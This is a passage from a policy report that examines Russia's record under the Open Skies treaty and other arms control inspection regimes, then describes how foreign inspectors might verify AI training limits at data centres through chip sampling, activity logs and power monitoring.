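The longest-running legal dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Flights from Kubinka airfield near Moscow could cover 5,500 kilometres. The Russian ministry said that between 2012 and 2014 some crews used about 1,600 of those kilometres to cross Kaliningrad repeatedly, disrupting its only international airport. Graef traces the complaint to one Polish flight in April 2014. That June, Russia limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres per mission.

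Russia argued that the treaty let it designate a new airfield in Kaliningrad and set a maximum distance for flights from it, as the United States had done in Alaska. It also said that 500 kilometres was enough to reach any point in the region. With the widest camera coverage, one flight could photograph 77 to 98% of Kaliningrad, compared with 2.7% of Alaska.

Graef finds that Russia interpreted the treaty too broadly. The treaty allows a special limit for a detached territory only if it is more than 600 kilometres away or lies beyond 35% of the maximum flight distance from an Open Skies airfield. Kaliningrad meets neither condition. Russia could set a limit for flights starting at the new airfield, but not for flights from Kubinka. Alaska is not comparable, because roughly 800 kilometres of Canada separate it from the rest of the United States, which exceeds the 600-kilometre threshold.

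The treaty gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic, so disruption at the airport did not legally justify the limit either. Russia's coverage figures suggest that the limit did modest harm, but they are not evidence that the treaty permitted it.

### The Georgian border

From May 2010, Russia kept observation flights at least 10 kilometres from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, according to a State Department report cited by the Heritage Foundation (2020). Both are breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia recognised as independent after its 2008 war with Georgia. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of a neighbouring state that is not a member, so the rule applied only if the two regions were independent states rather than part of Georgia, which was a member. No other member accepted Russia's view that they were independent.

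The zone covered only 0.02% of Russian territory, according to the ministry, and American cameras could photograph much of it from outside. The United States cared mainly about the precedent. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia was using the restriction to advance its claim that the regions were independent, according to 1TV's *U.S. to Withdraw from ‘Open Skies,’ Citing Russian Encroachment on Neighbors’ Sovereignty*.

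Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012. Russia called this a breach of the basic duty to host observers, and on the treaty's text alone it had a good case. In the October 2017 quota talks, Russia obtained a flight over Georgia, and Georgia refused to approve the full set of quotas for 2018. The quotas required consensus, so no member made routine flights that year.

The Georgian dispute better explains the delay that year than the American veto of Russia's cameras does, because the veto affected only Russian aircraft. The Congressional Research Service, however, attributes the delay to the veto.

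In spring 2018 Russia lifted the border restriction, on condition that Georgia accept its flights. Georgia did not, and in April 2019 Russia refused to let a Swedish, German and American team into the zone. Other flights were able to resume that year because Russia had not asked for a flight over Georgia in the latest quota talks.

### The refused flight and the Russian complaints

In September 2019 Russia approved a two-part American and Canadian flight, then cancelled the second part, which would have passed over a large military exercise called Tsentr. The ministry said air traffic controllers could not guarantee safety with so many aircraft and air defences in use. It said it had offered new dates and extra time, which the visitors declined.

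Safety was a real concern, but under the treaty the host should deal with it by coordinating or stopping the dangerous activity, or by proposing another route, height or time. Once both sides have agreed on a plan, controllers can order a change only because of circumstances beyond the host's control. Russia had scheduled the exercise itself, so it hardly counts as such a circumstance. A later date would also have been little use to observers who wanted to see the exercise.

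Russia had complaints of its own. The ministry listed five:

- Since 2015 the United States had refused to provide enough intermediate airfields for a Russian aircraft to arrive safely.
- In 2017 it cancelled overnight stops at several airfields, which made it harder for Russian crews to fly the full permitted distance.
- It capped flights over Hawaii at 900 kilometres, when the treaty's formula gave at least 1,160.
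- It kept flights over the Aleutian Islands within 24 nautical miles of the coast.
- It imposed altitude limits that the treaty did not mention.

The United States had imposed some of these restrictions in response to Russia's. *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a brief by the Deep Cuts group of American, German and Russian arms control specialists, describes the US limits on Russian flights over Pacific islands and Alaskan missile defence sites as reversible countermeasures. The ministry listed its complaints simply as violations and did not mention that Russia's conduct had prompted any of them. By 2020 each country was restricting the other's flights and citing the other's breaches.

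Members had settled similar disputes before. In 2016 Russia lifted altitude limits over Chechnya, and the United States opened all its island territories to flights after repeated Russian requests. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, only five more than its limit. The ministry called this a goodwill gesture that might lead to an agreement.

### Why the United States left

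Pompeo announced the American withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The United States gave formal notice the next day and left on 22 November. The treaty lets a member leave on six months' notice without giving a reason, so the United States did not have to show that Russia had committed a material breach, and it did not claim one.

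Pompeo also accused Russia of using the flights to choose infrastructure targets for its missiles. American intelligence and military officials had raised similar fears since 2016, when Russia was introducing digital cameras. Graef considers the charge far-fetched because the resolution limit had not changed since 2002. A Senate committee had concluded in 1993 that flights would reveal little or no sensitive defence information, and they revealed even less once sharper satellite images were on sale. Russian flights surely photographed American infrastructure, as the treaty allowed. The ministry replied that American crews photographed Russian infrastructure too, and that the United States had insisted on opening entire countries to the flights.

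Russia did violate the treaty, and its Kaliningrad limit was hard to defend. But the United States had stayed in the treaty despite ten years of the border zone and six of the Kaliningrad limit. The State Department acknowledged that the "vast majority" of flights went without incident. The Arms Control Association reported that critics of the withdrawal thought diplomacy could resolve the breaches. Two months before the announcement, Deep Cuts noted that Washington had said little about exactly how Russia could return to compliance.

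America's allies knew about the same violations and stayed. Twelve foreign ministers called the treaty "functioning and useful", and Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said the difficulties did not justify leaving. The main difference was that the allies needed the flights more than the United States did. American interest had already been weakening. In May 2018 a House committee blocked a plan to replace the country's two ageing observation aircraft, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. The violations gave the Trump administration a reason to leave, but it probably would have tolerated them if it had valued the treaty more.

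Joe Biden had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration did not reverse it. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would also have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a disputed legal shortcut. On 27 May the administration told Russia that the United States would not return. Biden's officials therefore appear to have shared the Trump administration's concern about the violations, though they may also have judged that the flights were not worth a fight in the Senate.

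### Photographs of Russia in American hands

After the United States left the treaty, it no longer had to accept Russian flights, but European members could still fly over Russia and might share their images with Washington. The Russian ministry had warned in May 2020 that Washington should not expect to keep its access to the data.

On 12 November Lavrov demanded that the remaining members make legally binding written promises to allow flights over all their territory, including American bases, and not to give the United States any data from flights over Russia.

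Both promises would mostly have repeated existing rules. The treaty already opened the whole of each member's territory. It also let members request images but required them to use these "exclusively" for the treaty's purposes, so a government would have found it hard to justify passing them to an outsider. Russia could inspect a camera before take-off and watch the crew seal the film, but it could not tell whether an allied defence ministry had later sent a copy to Washington, and a signed promise would not have changed that.

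On 11 December 2020, Russia submitted a draft decision on data to the treaty's commission, for discussion at a meeting on 25 January. On 17 December, Putin said that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and then make everything available to the Americans. Five days later, the foreign ministry told the treaty's other members to accept the draft in legally binding form before 1 January, or Russia would begin to withdraw. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission. On 15 January 2021, ten days before the scheduled meeting, Russia announced that it was starting to withdraw.

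Sokov, in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, attributes Russia's decision to withdraw to political motives and to concern that the United States would keep receiving data from the flights. The second concern was reasonable, but it was probably more about fairness than secrecy. American satellites already photographed Russia in detail, so the images would have added little. Russian officials also said in early 2021 that they might halt the withdrawal if the United States rejoined, which would have entitled it to the images. Russia evidently would not accept that the United States might see them without hosting Russian flights in return.

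Russia had complained about a milder version of this imbalance while the United States was still a member. NATO countries could share their images of Russia with each other, but they did not fly over one another, so Russia could not get images of them from other members.

An agreement can protect a host's secrets by limiting what inspectors record or who receives the records. New START relied heavily on the first method, for example by letting the host cover its reentry vehicles. Open Skies limited the resolution of its cameras but shared the images with up to 34 governments and relied on their promises for any further protection. This suggests that a host that distrusts its inspectors' allies would have more reason to accept an AI inspection that records very little than one that records a lot and promises confidentiality.

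Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June 2021, Russia gave formal notice on 18 June, and it left on 18 December. Its invasion of Ukraine ten weeks later makes the timing look suspicious, but Russia had started the withdrawal process a year earlier and was still offering to reconsider in spring 2021. It had also made timely flights over its territory almost impossible in late 2020 by imposing strict Covid quarantine on foreign teams.

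### The treaty without its two largest members

The treaty is still in force among the 32 countries listed in the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, including Ukraine and Belarus, but none of them can use it to fly over Russia or the United States. According to Graef, almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had flown more than half of its missions there. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and neither flew nor accepted missions in 2022.

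The Carnegie Moscow Center predicted in 2021 that the treaty would lose its rationale without Russia, and that flights among NATO members would be largely symbolic. The flights in 2025 mostly fit that prediction. Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights that year, according to a June 2026 report from the German Federal Foreign Office. Eight were over NATO countries, including Norway, Canada, France and the Baltic states, and four were over Georgia and over Bosnia and Herzegovina.

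The commission met in April, July and October 2025. The October session coincided with the treaty's fifth review conference in Vienna, which Bosnia and Herzegovina chaired (Karimkhanov, 2025, *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*). Germany said at the conference that it wanted to strengthen and develop the treaty. It lends its Airbus A319 observation aircraft to allies and partners for their own flights. The members have kept trained crews, certified cameras and working procedures, which would make it easier to resume flights over Russia if it ever rejoined.

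## Other inspections that Russia ended or still accepts

Russia has also ended foreign inspections of its army bases and exercises. But it remains in the Chemical Weapons Convention, offers a few civilian nuclear sites for international inspection, and hosts stations that detect nuclear tests. Comparing these agreements helps show whether Russia objects to all inspections or only to some kinds.

### Conventional forces in Europe

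The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each bloc could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example. Members exchanged data on their forces and inspected one another's bases. They destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons by the end of 1995 and have carried out more than 4,000 inspections.

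The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set limits that balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact. Those limits stopped making sense after the Pact dissolved in 1991 and most of its members later joined NATO. In 1999 the treaty's members agreed on an updated version. Russia ratified it, but NATO members would not do so until Russia kept its promises to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty. The suspension took effect that December and ended the treaty's inspections in Russia.

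Russia objected to the treaty's limits much more than to its inspections. In *On the reaction of Western States to Russia's withdrawal*, Zhdanova (2023), Russia's delegate in Vienna, blamed the withdrawal on NATO's expansion and its failure to ratify the updated version, and called Finland's entry into NATO the last straw. She did not complain about the inspections, and said Russia had hosted more of them than any other member.

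NATO members kept sending Russia data under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe until 2011. Russia formally left the treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend it. According to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), they thought it unacceptable to keep complying when Russia did not.

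The United States justified its own suspension by citing Russia's exit and its war in Ukraine as a fundamental change of circumstances, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Earlier in the year of that suspension, it had rejected a similar argument from Russia over New START. Zhdanova pointed out that NATO countries had criticised Russia in 2007 for suspending a treaty that had no clause on suspension, and were now doing the same. She was right about the inconsistency, but the American claim was stronger than Russia's because a treaty designed to balance NATO's forces against Russia's had little purpose once Russia had left.

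### Vienna Document visits

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the 57 members of the OSCE. Members exchange data on their forces every year and give notice of large exercises. They can check the data by visiting individual units, or inspect a chosen area for unannounced military activity. No country has to accept more than three area inspections a year.

Russia still accepted some of these visits in 2021, as its troops gathered near Ukraine. It refused to answer Ukraine's formal questions about the build-up but let a Swiss team inspect areas in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). In early 2022, shortly before the invasion, Russia stopped hosting visits, citing Covid.

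The timing makes the health explanation suspicious. On 26 January 2022, Russia told an OSCE forum that its joint exercise with Belarus was too small to require formal notice, according to the UK government's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*. Four weeks later, troops from that exercise invaded Ukraine. The U.S. Department of State found that the force was large enough to require notice. Inspectors could have checked Russia's claim on the ground, so Russia had a specific reason to keep them away. The New START pause was different because both governments had agreed to it two years before the war.

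Russia's official Covid pause was still in place at the end of 2024. Poland, Armenia and Tajikistan also had one, although Poland and Tajikistan allowed some activities. No country asked to inspect Russia that year.

Russia last supplied its annual data in December 2021. Its delegate repeated its two reasons for stopping in June 2025 (Kravchenko 2025, *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*). The first was reciprocity. Czechia had suspended its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine was withholding its own data, but Russia said both would still get the Russian data from other members. The second was that Russia's opponents had repeatedly passed information about Russian sites to a "third party", evidently Ukraine, which used it for "terrorist strikes".

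Reciprocity would have justified withholding data from Czechia and Ukraine, but Russia also withheld it from countries that were still sending theirs. Kravchenko complains that American notices arrived late, which suggests that the United States was still sending them. The risk of leaks is therefore the better argument for a complete halt. Russia had earlier had a similar fear that European governments would give their Open Skies photographs to the United States.

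Kravchenko was also more explicit than Putin, who had not quite claimed that New START inspectors would help Ukraine choose targets. In August 2022, the month Russia closed its nuclear bases to inspection, defence minister Sergei Shoigu had made a more general version of the argument, which is Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. Without trust, he said, "the verification mechanism actually becomes a source of intelligence information".

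Russia has not ruled out new agreements on conventional forces. Zhdanova said in *Об итогах деятельности Неофициальной рабочей группы по «Структурированному диалогу» в 2025 г* (April 2026) that Russia did not reject arms control in principle, but that new measures would be possible only if the West stopped trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. She also said any talks would have to cover NATO's expansion. Russia set much the same conditions for returning to New START.

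### The chemical weapons stockpile and later accusations

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and bans chemical weapons completely. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague.

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the world's largest stockpile. OPCW inspectors checked the declared weapons and monitored their destruction. Lysogorsky (2025), Russia's deputy industry minister, told members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in *Statement by Kirill Lysogorsky, Head of the Russian Delegation* that Russia finished in September 2017 "under strict international control". This is the best evidence that Russia will let international inspectors do demanding work at military sites. But Russia was getting rid of old weapons, so the inspectors learned little that could weaken its current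 forces. Foreign governments also paid part of the cost.

The inspectors could confirm that Russia had destroyed everything it declared, but not that it had declared everything. Western governments and Ukraine have since made several accusations:

- In March 2018, attackers used a military nerve agent against two people in England. The U.S. government (2018) cited the attack when it found Russia in breach of the convention.
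- Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 6,900 uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and February 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations*.
- In February 2026, five European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, according to FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026).

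Russia denies these accusations. Lysogorsky said Russia had offered expert analysis of the evidence and that others had rejected it. He accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself, including in a March 2025 drone attack that injured 16 Russian soldiers.

The strongest evidence from Ukraine is about which chemicals were present. The OPCW found the riot control agent CS in samples from the front, as the United States told the OPCW's executive council. The convention bans CS as a method of warfare. The United States (2025) also blames Russia for using chloropicrin, which has legal uses as a pesticide. Inspectors at a chemical plant could not tell whether an army would later put chloropicrin in grenades.

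Russia accepts the OPCW's role in checking declarations but not the power members gave it in 2018 to name those responsible for chemical attacks. Lysogorsky said Russia did not recognise this attribution work as legitimate. Russia has nevertheless stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, even after it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council in 2023.

### Inspecting chemical plants

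The OPCW also inspects commercial plants, because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons. It met its target of 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Russia still files declarations with the OPCW. It met the March 2026 deadline for declaring its 2025 activities and had filed its 2026 forecasts in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). These filings don't show whether inspectors have visited Russian plants since the invasion of Ukraine. Russia did host an OPCW team around April 2018, about a month after the Salisbury nerve agent attack, according to its defence ministry, cited in TASS's *Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out one inspection*.

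Declarations need checking even when governments are honest. Lysogorsky complained that exporting and importing countries reported different figures for 567 of the 1,613 chemical transfers (about 35%) in the OPCW's report for 2024. Many of these mismatches may be clerical errors, but they could also hide a diversion.

The OPCW's filings also show how little routine inspections can reveal about secret production. The convention applies its strictest controls to a short list of chemicals called Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents. The United States, China and Britain are among the 24 countries that had declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026, but Russia is not. If Russia makes nerve agents, it makes them somewhere that routine inspectors have no reason to visit.

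For such cases the convention provides challenge inspections, which let a member demand an inspection of a named place where it suspects a violation. The accused country cannot refuse outright, and must give inspectors some access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. But it can use managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets unrelated to the accusation. It may cover equipment, switch off computer screens, or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

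No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so Russia's promise to admit inspectors to a site it has not declared is untested. A member that requested one might face a similar demand in return, and would risk finding nothing because the inspected country would have days of warning.

At every plant, an inspector could learn commercial secrets such as a company's recipe, its production costs or the names of its customers. The OPCW binds its staff to confidentiality, and it can also limit what they learn by setting its chemical analysers to report only substances on a list relevant to the convention. The sensor at Votkinsk worked on a similar principle.

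The United States added to these protections. Its law implementing the convention bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Russia has not gone that far in its public statements, but Lysogorsky backed Chinese proposals to reduce the burden of inspections on industry. Both countries accept inspections of private companies, as long as they can limit the disruption and what inspectors take away.

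### Nuclear safeguards and test-ban stations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Russia, like the United States, accepts some voluntarily. It gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian sites, and the agency decides which to inspect.

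The agency has chosen very few sites, because it gains little by checking civilian material in a country that already has thousands of warheads. One is at Angarsk in Siberia, where Russia keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their fuel supply. Russia benefits from inspection there because it wants customers to trust the reserve, so the arrangement is poor evidence of how it would treat inspectors at a site it wanted to keep secret.

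Russia also hosts about 30 of the stations that monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. They record tremors, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles, and send the data to Vienna, which makes it available to all the treaty's signatories. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*, but said it would keep the stations running. It said the revocation matched the position of the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it.

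That same month, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that any arms control agreement with NATO countries was impossible for the time being, TASS reported. Russia was evidently still willing to share some data. Russian staff run the stations, so no foreign inspectors are needed, and Russia gets data from stations around the world in return for its own.

Russian control of the stations is also a weakness. After an explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data. The operators blamed communication problems, and Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. Foreign experts suspected that Russia was hiding what had exploded.

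The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on in 1963. Inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by several more countries, including the United States, China and now Russia. They would be most useful for very small tests, which the monitoring stations might miss. The U.S. Department of State has assessed that Russia carried out some nuclear tests after 1996 without giving the notice required by an older treaty, and says it remains concerned about activity at the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Russia denies testing, and the treaty does not yet allow an inspection to check.

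### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories. International staff would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that changes to the text would not fix it. US officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger US biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. The other members did not adopt the protocol without the United States.

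The American argument had some force because the trade-off between detecting weapons work and protecting trade secrets is unusually severe in biology. The same tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a crew can sterilise it in hours, so inspectors who found it clean would have learned little about past weapons work. But a sample of a company's production strain could give a competitor most of what it needed to copy the product. Chemical inspectors can screen for a list of banned substances, whereas a dangerous microbe may have a legal use in vaccine research.

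Supporters of the protocol replied that repeated visits would still make a large secret programme harder to run. They also pointed out that American negotiators had helped weaken the visits they later called ineffective. The supporters may have been right about large programmes, but random visits to declared sites would have been much less likely to expose a small programme at an undeclared site.

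Russia has since called for a binding protocol and blamed the United States for blocking it. Russia risks little by supporting a protocol while the United States remains opposed. During the negotiations, Russia also pushed for lists of agents and permitted quantities, which other countries feared would narrow the ban.

Russia's position has had only one real test, which began in 1992 when the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with non-military ones. American and British teams visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams made visits in return. The arrangement collapsed before anyone inspected a Russian military laboratory, because the three governments could not agree on rules for military sites.

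The U.S. Department of State still describes those laboratories as inaccessible and assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. Its published evidence includes Russia's incomplete declarations and the renovation of a former Soviet weapons institute in Sergiyev Posad. This evidence doesn't prove that Russia is making weapons, but it would be a good reason for a visit. Russia denies having such a programme and has made similar accusations against the United States and Ukraine.

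### What separates the agreements Russia kept

The table compares these cases with New START and Open Skies. The ratings of sensitivity and cost are judgments.

| Agreement and Russia's position | Who inspects | What they check | Sensitivity | Reciprocal? | Cost of leaving for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START: suspended in 2023, expired in 2026 | American officials | Nuclear forces | Very high | Yes | Loses inspections and data on American forces |
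| Open Skies: left in 2021 | Teams from member states | Any territory, from the air | Moderate | Yes, until the United States left | Loses flights over Europe |
| Conventional forces treaty: suspended in 2007, left in 2023 | Teams from member states, many in NATO | Bases and heavy weapons | High | Yes | Low, since Russia thought the limits outdated |
| Vienna Document: no visits since 2022, no annual data since 2021 | Teams from OSCE states, including neutral ones | Army units and exercises | High, especially in wartime | Yes, but now incomplete | Low, since it is not legally binding |
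| Chemical Weapons Convention: still a member | OPCW staff | Declared weapons and chemical plants | Low to moderate at declared sites | Yes | High, through trade limits and lost standing |
| IAEA safeguards: still accepts | IAEA staff | A few civilian sites | Low | No, Russia volunteers | Modest, mainly to its reputation as a nuclear exporter |
| Test-ban stations: still hosts | Nobody, since Russian staff run them | Signs of nuclear explosions | Low | Mostly, since other countries host stations too | Could lose data from other countries |
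| Biological protocol: says it favours one | International staff, if adopted | Laboratories and factories | High | Yes, if adopted | None, since it never took effect |

Russia kept the agreements run by international organisations and ended those under which other governments sent their own teams. It may therefore mind American or NATO inspectors more than international ones. Another possible explanation is that most of the visits Russia ended exposed its current forces, while those it still accepts mainly concern civilian sites. Russia also stopped visits by neutral countries under the Vienna Document, which gives some reason to think that the inspectors' nationality is not the whole explanation.

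The consequences of leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention probably also discourage Russia from withdrawing. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so Russian companies would lose business. Withdrawal would also make the accusations against Russia look more credible, and might annoy China, whose proposals on industry inspections Russia supports. Russia faced no comparable consequences when it stopped Vienna Document visits.

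Russia accepted some inspectors even while at war. In September 2022, weeks after closing its nuclear bases to the Americans, it let the IAEA station experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops had occupied. The agency has complained of delays and restricted access to parts of the plant. Russia also had its own reasons to want the experts there, because it accused Ukraine of shelling the plant and their presence might discourage attacks.

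## What inspectors of an AI data centre would do and see

Most inspectors in the earlier cases went to places with a fairly clear purpose, such as missile bases and chemical weapons depots. An AI data centre holds thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. The same chips can run a model that answers customers' questions one week and train a military system the next. No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors access to such sites, but researchers have worked out much of what inspectors would do there.

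Daley examines the problems of verification using a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China promise to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask for managed access to a site if the two did not match.

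Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would require approval for training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those that use more than 10²⁴. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

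Inspectors would need to confirm that declared runs were what the operator claimed, that chips at known data centres did nothing else, and that no country had hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals. Visits to declared sites can help with the first two, but not with finding hidden data centres.

### A visit to a declared site

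Export controls offer the nearest working model. The United States restricts where companies can send advanced chips, and officials can visit buyers to check that the chips are still there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how such a visit should go. With additions from proposals on training, an inspection could follow these steps:

1. The operator sends an inventory of its chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. Under a training treaty, it would add a list of declared runs.
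2. Inspectors compare the number of chips on site with the inventory. They then choose chips at random and read their serial numbers.
3. They examine the network links. Thousands of chips can train one model efficiently only if fast connections join them, so the cabling shows which chips could be working together.
4. They compare electricity records with the declared work.
5. They seal machines that the operator says are switched off, and check any seals and cameras from the previous visit.
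6. They take a sample of the chips' activity logs and compare it with the declared runs.
7. They photograph the equipment, recording the time and place, and list any discrepancies in a report.

A 2026 indictment shows how an operator might fool inspectors who rely on serial numbers. American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

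Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check their escorts' identities, look for altered labels and make sure the machines run. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it.

Inspectors could also examine chips without entering the building. Shavit (2023) suggests in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that operators could remove the selected chips, take out any storage and send the chips to a neutral site. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar check for exported chips, giving owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a place such as an American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year at one American supercomputing centre, so the extra work would be small. But inspectors who saw only the chips would learn nothing about the cabling or the machines around them in the data centre.

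### How many chips to check

Call a chip irregular if it is missing, fake or altered. If a share *q* of the chips is irregular, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all look correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one irregular chip, inspectors need

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *q*)

If 1% of the chips are irregular, the formula gives 298.1, so inspectors must check 299.

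| Share of chips that are irregular | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the data centre. They need about 299 whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million, and about 260 if it has only 1,000. New START's inspectors could open only one missile per visit, so a single visit to a data centre could give much better odds of catching a violation. But inspectors who choose serial numbers from the inventory would never find chips that the operator left off it. To find those, they would have to choose positions in the racks.

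Shavit applies the same reasoning to catching an undeclared training run. Suppose each chip occasionally saves a record of its work. Inspectors then need to find one chip that took part in the run and saved a record of it. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, the share of such chips is

*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

Here *H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, *T* is the interval in days, and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. The first part is the smallest share of the owner's chips that could complete the run in time. The second is the chance that a given chip saved at least one record, if it saves *f* records a day on average. If a chip saves one record every ten days on average and the interval is 30 days, that chance is 95%.

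Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. The inspectors would have to check about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 3,000 to catch one of 2.6 × 10²⁴. By the same formula, they would have to check about 7,600 a year to catch a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

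Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. On that basis, about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate assumed ten million chips. There are now about 20 million, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), so the inspectorate might have to be about twice as large.

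### What a correct count leaves unknown

If inspectors check 299 chips and every one is genuine, they can be fairly confident that the operator has the chips it declared, but they still do not know what the chips computed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. An operator could complete a banned run between two monthly visits and show inspectors the same chips each time.

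*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests that inspections will probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep activity logs. In a method Shavit proposes, a chip's built-in software would at random moments copy the part of the model in its memory and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original. The operator would keep the copy and a full record of the training run, and the inspectors would get the hash.

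When inspectors ask about a hash, the operator must produce a training record that leads to the saved part of the model from which the hash was computed. The two sides then check the record together, for example by repeating parts of the training. In principle, this would show how much computation the training run used without giving inspectors the model or its data.

The scheme has several gaps. An owner with unlimited access to a chip could tamper with its software, which is one reason inspectors would still have to examine chips in person. Manufacturers have already sold many chips without the necessary security features. Shavit also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

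Inspectors could instead record the data going in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would hash and timestamp all traffic, so that the operator could later show that its declared work matched the record.

Checking work in this way is much easier if repeating it gives exactly the same result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software for running finished models gives identical results, provided the inspectors know certain settings. They could then pass or fail the declared work according to whether the results match. Shavit expects training to be harder to reproduce exactly.

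Electricity use provides evidence that does not depend on the operator's chips or software. Large training runs alternate between computation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and hiding them made training much more expensive. But the study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training.

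In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor on a real chip's power cable to detect nearly all undeclared training, usually within seconds. The method compares the chip's current with an earlier recording of permitted work, and it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts that recording.

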